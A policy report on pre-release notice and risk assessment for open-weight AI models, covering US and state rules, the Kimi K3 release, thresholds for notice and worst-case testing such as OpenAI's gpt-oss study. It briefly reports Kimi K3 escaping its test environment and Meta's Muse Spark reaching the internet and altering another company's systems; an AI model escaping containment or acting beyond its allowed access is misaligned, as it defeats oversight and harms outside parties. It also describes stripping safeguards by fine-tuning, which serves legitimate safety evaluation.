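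The 30-day period was a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public can wait longer than 30 days for a model, because the period runs before trusted partners get access and public release normally comes after that, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out. An open-weight developer could follow this sequence easily enough by uploading the weights last. Officials decided otherwise two months after the order, and by then a Chinese model had changed the argument.

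### Kimi K3 and the August exclusion

According to The Wire China (2026), Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding within a day of Moonshot's announcement on 16 July 2026, the first Chinese model to do so. On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about how AI was advancing. The Ministry of Commerce's discussions with other laboratories did not stop the upload of Kimi K3 on 27 July.

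The release set off an argument in Washington, mainly about competition and theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips and of distilling American models (training a new model on their outputs). The administration weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of this, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted more scrutiny of open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules made in the name of safety could entrench the largest companies. On 24 July dozens of companies defended open weights in a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

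The widely reported evaluations from the eleven days before the upload were Moonshot's own benchmarks and public rankings like the coding leaderboard, which measured how well the model performed. A misuse assessment would have measured other things, such as how much the weights help an attacker once someone has removed the safeguards. At least one worrying finding became public after the upload. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published on 13 August, MacCarthy (2026) cited cybersecurity researchers who reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it hadn't broken into anyone else's systems. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, doesn't say when the researchers ran the test. Outsiders could have found the problem during the eleven days, while Moonshot could still hold the upload back, only if hosted access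 was enough to run the test without the weights.

Governments already knew the release date, but a formal notice could also have given them Moonshot's own assessment and a contact for questions. American officials appear to have spent much of the interval considering whether to punish the company.

On 4 August the White House previewed its new testing framework to industry in a closed meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing several unnamed sources, reported that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It also reported that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. Bloomberg's sources gave a similar account in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, adding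 that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would not be subject to testing.

When officials review a closed model, they store it in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it, and expect the company to limit its own employees' access during the 30 days. They also asked for versions as close as possible to the public release. All of this would be at least as useful for an open model, since the version officials test would be the one people download and keep.

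A voluntary scheme couldn't have compelled Moonshot to take part in any case. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That explains why the scheme doesn't cover Chinese laboratories, but it doesn't justify leaving out American ones, which the government can invite as easily as it invites OpenAI. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which under the reported definition would be enough to exempt that model from review.

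The exclusion may not have lasted. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told industry at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reach frontier capability. But the administration had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so an open-weight developer that wasn't at the meetings has to ask whether the review covers its model. MacCarthy adds that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may fear export controls. An American developer may therefore want to ask even though no rule requires it to.

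### Washington since September

Later federal measures have dealt mostly with how companies supervise their own models. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the voluntary one-page accord commits them to internal controls, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluation. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and that by 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for internal controls and have held a meeting of an independent board committee. These steps would produce useful material for a notice, such as an auditor's findings, but none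 of them requires a company to tell the government before it publishes weights.

A mandatory reporting duty may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October 2026 and told to report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering requiring developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Developers would file these reports only after something had gone wrong, so the duty wouldn't give the government notice of a planned release.

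The government might also lack the capacity to review any notice it received. Its testing centre in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

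Congress has approached open weights mainly as a matter of dependence on China. In November, Republicans on the House homeland security committee and the select committee on China reported that American companies widely use Chinese open models. According to one data source, 60% of American requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, writes that a central recommendation of the report is to build up an American alternative, but finds the report vague about the specific security risks of the Chinese models. If Congress wants more American open releases, it may be reluctant to require a waiting period before them.

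### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers must publish a report on their website about a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers open-weight releases.

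Under the law, a developer can post the report "at the same time" as the weights, leaving the state no chance to respond before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a broadly similar approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Both laws make it easier to check after release whether a company assessed its model, which may well make companies more careful beforehand.

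### A working precedent: the encryption email

The United States has some experience with rules that require notice but not permission. In the 1990s, anyone who wanted to put strong encryption source code on the internet generally needed an export licence, because foreigners could download it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule in court as a restriction on speech. In 2000 the government largely replaced the licence for public source code with an email. The publisher had to send a copy of the code or its web address to the Commerce Department and a coordinator at the NSA by the time of publication, but did not have to wait for a reply.

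In March 2021 the Commerce Department narrowed the notice requirement for open-source cryptography to "non-standard" methods, meaning those that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. Most open-source projects use standard methods, so they no longer need to give notice.

The encryption rule is an attractive model for open weights because source code and weights are both files that spread at once and can't be recalled, and because a volunteer could comply in five minutes. The 2021 change also suggests a sensible path for a new rule, which is to start with a simple duty and drop the ordinary cases once officials no longer learn anything from the notices. But the encryption email gives the government no time and contains no assessment. The agencies had experts who could work out what the code did by reading it. Nobody can read a file of weights that way, and testing takes weeks.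 A notice for frontier models would have to arrive earlier and contain more information, which would make it a heavier burden than the encryption email.

A duty to notify might also be easier to defend in an American court than a licence, because it leaves the publisher free to publish. A long compulsory wait would weaken that defence. The NTIA records comments arguing that publishing weights is protected speech, some of which cite the Bernstein case. It also records the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that there is no general free-speech right to publish them.

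### Proposals for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known proposals for going further, in three steps during 2026. In June he wrote that frontier models should undergo compulsory technical testing, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail (Turan, 2026), which is a form of authorisation. For open weights, only the power to block would be effective, so testing would have to finish before the upload.

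His July post, which Anthropic published on the day Kimi K3's weights appeared, applied the idea to open weights. He denied having called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argued that barring American companies from using Chinese models would protect his own industry from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The rule would leave it to the tests to determine whether open models carry extra risk, instead of assuming that they do.

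At the end of November he proposed that American legislators adopt five rules, which the Greek outlet Infocom summarises. Government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out compulsory tests. Risk assessments would cover a company's internal use of a model as well as its release to others. Evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees. The authorities could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to help improve future models, though this rule would not delay publication. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version itself.

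Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open competitors faced delays. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that the company also sells to the American government and military, and argues that its worry about capable AI in Chinese hands is therefore about which state holds power, not about safety. That criticism applies more to the part about China than to the part about testing, which would bind Anthropic's own models too. Testing before release is also harder on open developers in one respect, because a closed developer whose model fails can add filters to its service and try again, which open developers can't do.

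Others have suggested compulsory review with different powers. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, would require an independent evaluation of whether a model is safe to release before any frontier launch in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely supervise themselves, and companies would have a significant say in the reviews. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews a proposal that would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory but give CAISI no power to block a release. Developers could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline, which makes this proposal the closest of these to notice with a waiting period. The institute observes that the strength of such a rule depends on the evaluator's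 capacity. With a budget of 10 million dollars a year, CAISI might often fail to finish its tests by the deadline, and developers would then release the weights on schedule.

### Proposals that attach conditions to openness

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose granting openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. National AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. They could ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that supports precise claims about a system's safety with evidence. Most models would stay fully open. A model that exceeds the thresholds but has clear scientific value could be released only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments without receiving the weights.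 Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness.

The main duty is to assess the model, and the developer must finish doing so before publication. If a government keeps the standards voluntary, the developer makes the final decision about which tier its model belongs in, and the paper documents how unevenly companies have judged such questions so far. If the standards become law, the thresholds amount to a permit requirement.

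The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, worries that America publishes too few open models. Its *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories protection from antitrust law, which they want in order to cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Participation would be voluntary. If a company accepted, every government would know months ahead roughly when to expect its next release, without anyone having to file a notice. The schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models, because a company would need to release weights by the promised date to keep its legal protection.

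### Notice between governments

Under all the rules in force described here, developers notify only their own regulator or the public. Several proposals come close to an international procedure for open weights. Amodei wrote in July that testing "would need to be global" and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China has its own interest in preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. Özcan and colleagues want the international network of AI safety institutes to develop common standards and evaluation practices, partly to help countries that build no frontier models but can download them. MacCarthy proposes that the United States make compliance with its safety rules a condition of market access for all models, open and closed, which would give it something to offer China in talks about shared risks. In his view,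 exempting open models gave up that incentive.

These ideas concern common tests more than the exchange of notices. Common tests would help, since a foreign government can act on a result only if it trusts the method, but they do not specify who would notify whom or how long before release. The Article 52 notice offers a more modest start. The Commission will often know months ahead that a very capable model is coming. If developers told it which of those models they planned to release as open weights, it could give other governments a general warning without revealing trade secrets. That would require the developers' agreement or a change in the law, and it would cover only models whose developers take the EU market seriously enough to notify the Commission.

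## Deciding which releases need notice

If every upload of model weights required notice, officials would have to read thousands of reports about harmless models. According to Casper and colleagues, platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies. Testing for misuse at that scale would be harder still, because fine-tuning each model to see what it can do without safeguards takes a lot of computing power. A notice rule therefore has to apply to only a few releases, so it needs a clear trigger and an exemption for releases that add little risk.

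### The event that triggers the duty

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available. American officials have used the looser phrase "widely available", which NTIA explains as meaning that the public can download the weights from the internet or obtain them by other means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) also uses this phrase, and counts a model as open even if the developer excludes some users, for example by age, or forbids some uses. The looser phrase suits a notice rule better, because a developer can't avoid the rule by making users tick a box before they download the weights.

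One could define a notifiable release as the first act that makes a model's weights available to the general public, if those weights, alone or combined with what is already public, add significantly to the risk of serious harm. The word "first" excludes mirrors of files that people can already download, and "combined" covers a developer that publishes a model in pieces. The definition excludes hosted access because the developer can still switch it off.

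### Six hard cases

A developer that offers only a gated download has arguably published nothing, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce. They cite LLaMA 1, which Meta offered to approved researchers in early 2023 and which soon spread far beyond them. But Tse and colleagues recommend controlled downloads as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness at less risk, and developers will have less reason to restrict downloads if doing so brings the same paperwork as an open release. The notice requirement could depend on how the developer screens applicants. If it approves nearly everyone who fills in a form, the release is public in practice and needs notice. If it checks each applicant, it could wait to give notice until it widens access.

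Sharing weights with a few partners is harder to classify. Outside testers sometimes need the weights to do their job, and a developer that must give full notice before hiring them may test less. But a partner may leak the weights, which would release them without notice. A short confidential filing would address most of this by telling officials who holds copies and how they protect them, without starting a waiting period.

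The most common case will be a further-trained version of a public base model. Most such versions are harmless, and many come from hobbyists who would struggle to write a risk assessment. But further training can add a lot of capability, as it did for GLM-5.3, whose base model was unchanged. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to training data, later training methods, architecture, tool use or the mode of release. They also say assessors should test what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. If the base model's assessors did this well, a new version needs fresh notice only when its capabilities exceed those they found.

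A compressed copy of a model doesn't need its own notice if the developer's original notice assumes that people will compress the model. Compressed copies contain no new capability, and volunteers make them within days of a release, so requiring notice for each would achieve little. Compression does let more people run the model, which is the argument for requiring notice. The blogger erogol claims to have run a compressed Kimi K3 on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, though at only about one token (a fragment of a word) every two seconds. That is too slow for most purposes, but it shows why the original notice shouldn't rely on the price of hardware to limit who can run the model.

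A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. A merge could combine one model's skill at finding software flaws with another's willingness to answer anything. Merging needs little or no new training, so a rule based on computing power wouldn't cover it. But anyone can already download the original models, and the person who merges them may not have helped build any of them. Notice makes most sense if one of the original models isn't yet public, or if tests show that the merged model is clearly more dangerous than any of them.

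Finally, a developer may publish a component separately. Tse and colleagues describe research, so far only at small scale, that puts selected capabilities into modules during training so that the developer can withhold them at release. If a company published a model without its virology module and uploaded the module a year later, the second upload would be the dangerous one, even if the file were small. A developer should therefore judge a component by what people can do once they combine it with the public parts. Software that lets a model use tools can also make the model more dangerous, but a rule that covered such software would apply to many ordinary programmers. It seems better to require notice only for weights, and to have assessors test them with good tools.

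### Marginal risk as an exemption

A developer could qualify for an exemption by showing that its release carries little marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk. It also included the possibility that a release could reduce risk if defenders gained more from the model than attackers did.

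Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps. Suppose a developer wants an exemption for a model that writes convincing scam emails:

1. **Name the threat.** The developer says who would send the emails, how, and with what resources.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Criminals already send scam emails without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These include spam filters and laws against fraud.
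4. **Show the added risk.** If filters catch a scam whether a person or a machine wrote it, the model may add little. If it lets criminals tailor a million emails at once, it may add a lot.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Open models might help here too, for example by improving the filters.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The developer might be assuming that criminals won't find a cheaper way to run the model.

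Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people can adapt an open model to depict a particular person and many such models run on a phone or laptop. The judgment on security flaws dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so an exemption based on it should have expired by now.

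Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of holding the model back. This is less of a problem for a notice rule, since the developer can publish after giving notice. They also warn that the framework covers only known risks. That limitation is more serious here, because a developer could be exempted for every threat on the list and still release a model with a danger nobody had listed.

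Exempting releases that add little risk is also somewhat circular, because a developer has to assess the risk to know whether its release qualifies. To limit the work, a rule could let the developer file a one-page claim of exemption that names an existing public model and gives evidence that the new one is no more dangerous. Officials would then need to read only the doubtful claims closely.

Whether a release needs notice depends heavily on what it is compared with. The fair comparison is with what an attacker can get from a hosted model in practice. If developers could compare raw capability with closed models instead, nearly every open release would be exempt, because the best closed models are usually more capable than the best open ones. But an attacker using a hosted model has to get past its safeguards and may lose the account. Kapoor and colleagues rightly add that these safeguards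 often fail, so one can't assume that closed models are safe either.

### Small increases that add up

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The marginal risk therefore looked small, as OpenAI concluded. But the best models on that test were within five points of estimated human expert performance. A release can add almost no risk when existing models are already close to a dangerous level.

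The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a substantial total, even if each one looks acceptable. This is the main objection to using marginal risk as an exemption. For example, if a rule exempts any model up to 5% more capable than the best public one, ten such releases in a row could raise public capability by 63% without any notice. OpenAI's study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), recommends also considering absolute risk for the same reason.

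A fixed reference date would stop the drift. Developers would compare each release with the models that were public on, say, 1 January 2026, so every later increase would count towards the total. But over time, more ordinary models would need notice, including some weaker than models anyone can already download. Periodic review avoids this. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly check whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release, and officials could do the same for a notice rule. They would then have to decide openly whether a higher level of public capability is acceptable, a decision nobody makes under an automatic exemption. However, several releases can still go out without notice between reviews.

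### A fixed line or a moving one

Releases can be measured against a fixed threshold, which stays at the same level of computing power or capability until officials change it, or a moving one, which rises whenever someone publishes a better model. The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) used both in its first export controls on model weights, introduced in January 2025.

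The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the Bureau treated computing power as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Published weights were exempt because American export regulations don't apply to published technology in general. So a company needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in China, and officials would normally refuse it, but the company could publish the same weights for everyone in China without a licence.

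The rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold was 10^26 operations or the figure for that published model, whichever was higher. If a company anywhere in the world had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence. This made sense for export control, because there is no point in keeping a model from people who can download a stronger one. But if a notice rule had the same exemption, developers not subject to the rule could raise its threshold for everyone by publishing models trained with more operations.

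Models derived from open weights were exempt too, unless the additional training was large. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Developers can easily check this limit, but it misses changes that add a lot of capability with little computation. Companies could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the Bureau for a ruling, and a notice rule could offer the same choice.

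The rule never really operated. Two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the government had stopped enforcing the rule without formally removing it from the federal regulations, though people often describe it as rescinded. The rule therefore offers a detailed design for such a line but hardly any evidence of how one works in practice.

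### Three tiers below, at and above the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues compare each release with the best closed models, a different reference point that also moves over time. They propose that a developer whose model exceeds the best closed models should do its most intensive evaluation before publishing, commission an outside audit and keep monitoring after release. If the model matches them, the developer should use standardised tests and shared safety guidance. For models well below them, simplified evaluation and industry self-governance are enough. The tiers set how much evaluation is needed, but a government could also require notice for the upper two. It would have to decide how to treat models slightly below the frontier, because the lowest tier covers only those "well below" it.

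The lowest tier would spare small developers work on models far below the frontier. But closed models keep improving, so a capability level that called for an outside audit one year may count as well below the frontier the next, although it is no less dangerous. Tse and colleagues reduce this problem by also setting red lines, outcomes they consider unacceptable wherever the frontier is. They add that open models should reach a given danger threshold at a lower capability level than closed ones, because the developer can't control how people use them.

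### Three invented releases

The numbers in this example are invented. Officials score models, with their safeguards removed, from 0 to 100 on how much they help a small gang break into a hospital's network. On 1 January the best public model scores 50. Three companies then publish models called Alder, Birch and Cedar. The fixed line requires notice for a score of 60 or more. The moving line requires it when a model beats the best public one by more than 5 points. A model counts as "level with" the closed frontier if it is within 5 points of the best closed model, and "well below" it if it trails by more than 10.

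| Invented release | Score | Best public model before it | Fixed line | Moving line | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, March | 58 | 50 | No notice | Notice | 60 | At the frontier |
| Birch, June | 62 | 58 | Notice | No notice | 75 | Well below |
| Cedar, September | 66 | 62 | Notice | No notice | 90 | Well below |

The two lines give opposite results for all three models. Alder is a large jump but scores just under 60, so the fixed line exempts it. Birch and Cedar each improve on the previous model by only 4 points, so the moving line exempts both, although together they raise public capability by 8 points. If 1 January were the fixed reference date, with the same 5-point allowance, Birch would be 12 points ahead and Cedar 16, and both would need notice. Under the tiers, Alder gets more scrutiny than Cedar, although Cedar is more dangerous.

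The Birch example also shows how easily measurement error or timing can change whether a release is exempt. The threat is the gang, the existing risk is what it can already do with Alder, and the existing defences are the hospital's own, which the test network should copy. The added risk is then 4 points. If that figure could be off by 3 points either way, the real increase is between 1 and 7, and the rule has to specify whether the developer or the public gets the benefit of the doubt. If Birch had been ready in March, its developer would have owed notice for publishing before Alder, but could have avoided it by publishing a day after Alder instead.

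A rule that required notice when a release crossed either line would cover all three models. It would produce more notices, and many unremarkable models would eventually cross the fixed line, so officials would need to raise it occasionally. They should do so only after a review, because automatic increases would bring back the drift that the fixed line was meant to prevent.

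## Assessing the weights before they are published

The scores for Alder, Birch and Cedar assumed that someone had already removed each model's safeguards and measured what it could do. With a real model, this is the hardest part of a pre-release assessment, and few developers of open weights seem to do it well. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and it proposes "proportional" approaches that account for those risks. Only one of the 37 families met all of approaches PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

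A common safety test counts how often a model refuses harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can train those refusals away, so the test doesn't measure what a determined attacker could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b, includes a test that asked for long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI's researchers had trained to comply and to do better at biology outscored human experts.

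A worst-case assessment measures what the weights can do after a skilled adversary has altered them. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, in which the assessor sends questions and grades the answers, give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, while tests on altered copies give a better estimate of the upper bound. An assessor still needs the ordinary tests because most users never alter the weights, and the difference between the two results shows how much of the model's safety depends on its safeguards.

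A full assessment has seven steps:

1. Name the harms, and the people who might cause them.
2. Test the model as the developer intends to publish it.
3. Alter it as those people might, and test it again.
4. Compare the results with what those people can already get.
5. Estimate what it would cost them to remove the safeguards.
6. Decide whether to release the weights, and to whom.
7. Record the assumptions, the gaps and the likely error.

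### Who the adversary is

Testers first choose which adversary to simulate, because that determines how hard they should try. A test with a budget of a few hundred dollars provides little evidence of what a criminal group with a million dollars could do.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, compares the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Many of the policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and some describe no adversary. Most of the descriptions come from companies with closed models. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, although they have the most reason to think about adversaries.

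He proposes describing an adversary by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The lowest and highest are:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing app | Does things with AI that the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has an expert's intuition and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
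| Operational infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large facilities that can run for years |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | More than six months |

Zhang's first example is a radicalised researcher who has graduate training in microbiology and access to a university laboratory, works alone over several months, and has little money. The second is a group of five criminals who have more money and know more about AI but don't know much about their targets, and who want results within a week. Quizzing the model on biology would reveal little about how much it could help the researcher, who already knows the answers, so the assessor should test whether it helps with planning. For the criminals, it matters more whether the model can fill the gaps in their knowledge. An assessor who called both "moderately capable" could easily run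 the wrong tests.

People can still assign the wrong level. For example, Zhang writes that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, but assigns the level for people who run their own models. A rule that used the taxonomy would need someone to check the assignments. It would still improve on the present labels, because a reader can spot and correct such a mistake.

Tse and colleagues use a simpler scheme of four types: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. Testing for each type separately isn't enough, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to use. The assessor should also ask what an ordinary user could do with a copy that the most capable adversary has altered.

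### Altering the model: the gpt-oss study

OpenAI's researchers assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. In Zhang's terms, this description specifies the adversary's skill and money, but not the size of the group, the time it has, or whether it has a laboratory. These omissions matter more for biology than for hacking, because biology requires someone to do physical work.

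The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with hacking puzzles, to see how capable it could become. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from a worrying level.

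The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The altered model also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity, where OpenAI considered o3 well short of High.

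OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability of open models without substantially advancing the frontier, and said the results had contributed to its decision to publish. In the abstract of the version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for a 2026 conference, the researchers instead wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. The study measured answers to questions and performance in simulated exercises, so conclusions about harm require judgment.

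How reassuring the comparison is depends on the models OpenAI chose, and its choices bias the result in opposite directions. It didn't alter the rival open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already do with them and overstates what gpt-oss adds. But it used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most that anyone could extract from the hosted model. A real attacker would probably have got less out of o3, so this choice makes gpt-oss seem to add less than it does. OpenAI's researchers disclosed both choices. They couldn't include two of the rival models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, in the SecureBio tests because those models came out after the analysis was complete.

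### What outside review changed

Before the release, OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations and classed 6 as highly urgent (METR, 2025). OpenAI said it had adopted 9, while METR counts 8 as adopted and one more as partly addressed.

Some of the changes made the results more trustworthy. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also added training data that more closely resembled the test, so that a poor score would be less likely to reflect a lack of practice. METR had good reason to concentrate on ProtocolQA, because the reference model, o3, had already passed the expert level on the other three biology evaluations. METR describes o3 as close to the High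 threshold, so it is less reassuring that gpt-oss scored slightly below o3.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore read the scores but can't tell how close they came to the thresholds.

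METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it gave no opinion on whether to publish the weights. It first worked from results for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, because the experiments on gpt-oss came later. It signed a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI, which asked it to remove one reference to a confidential draft. METR says its conclusions didn't change. Nobody asked it to consider adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that heavily retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result. Releasing that version could be as dangerous as deliberate misuse, and the company might not realise the risk.

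When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines has since run such tests on compliant versions of Inkling.

### Choosing what to compare with

An estimate of marginal risk depends on the models used for comparison, and the right ones differ by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. But on its index of cyber capability, the leading open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. An assessor who used the general figure for a cyber assessment would overestimate the model's cyber capability.

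The result of an assessment also depends on the tasks it uses. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that on its narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Narrow tasks test skills separately, but an attacker also has to combine them over hours or days against a defended network, and a model that is good at the separate skills can be poor at combining them.

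Refusals can also distort the comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test on it. An assessor shouldn't record an unfinished test as a low score, because the model may still have the ability. Attackers meet the same refusals, so it is better to report two comparisons, one with the closed model's full ability and one with what testers could get from the service customers use.

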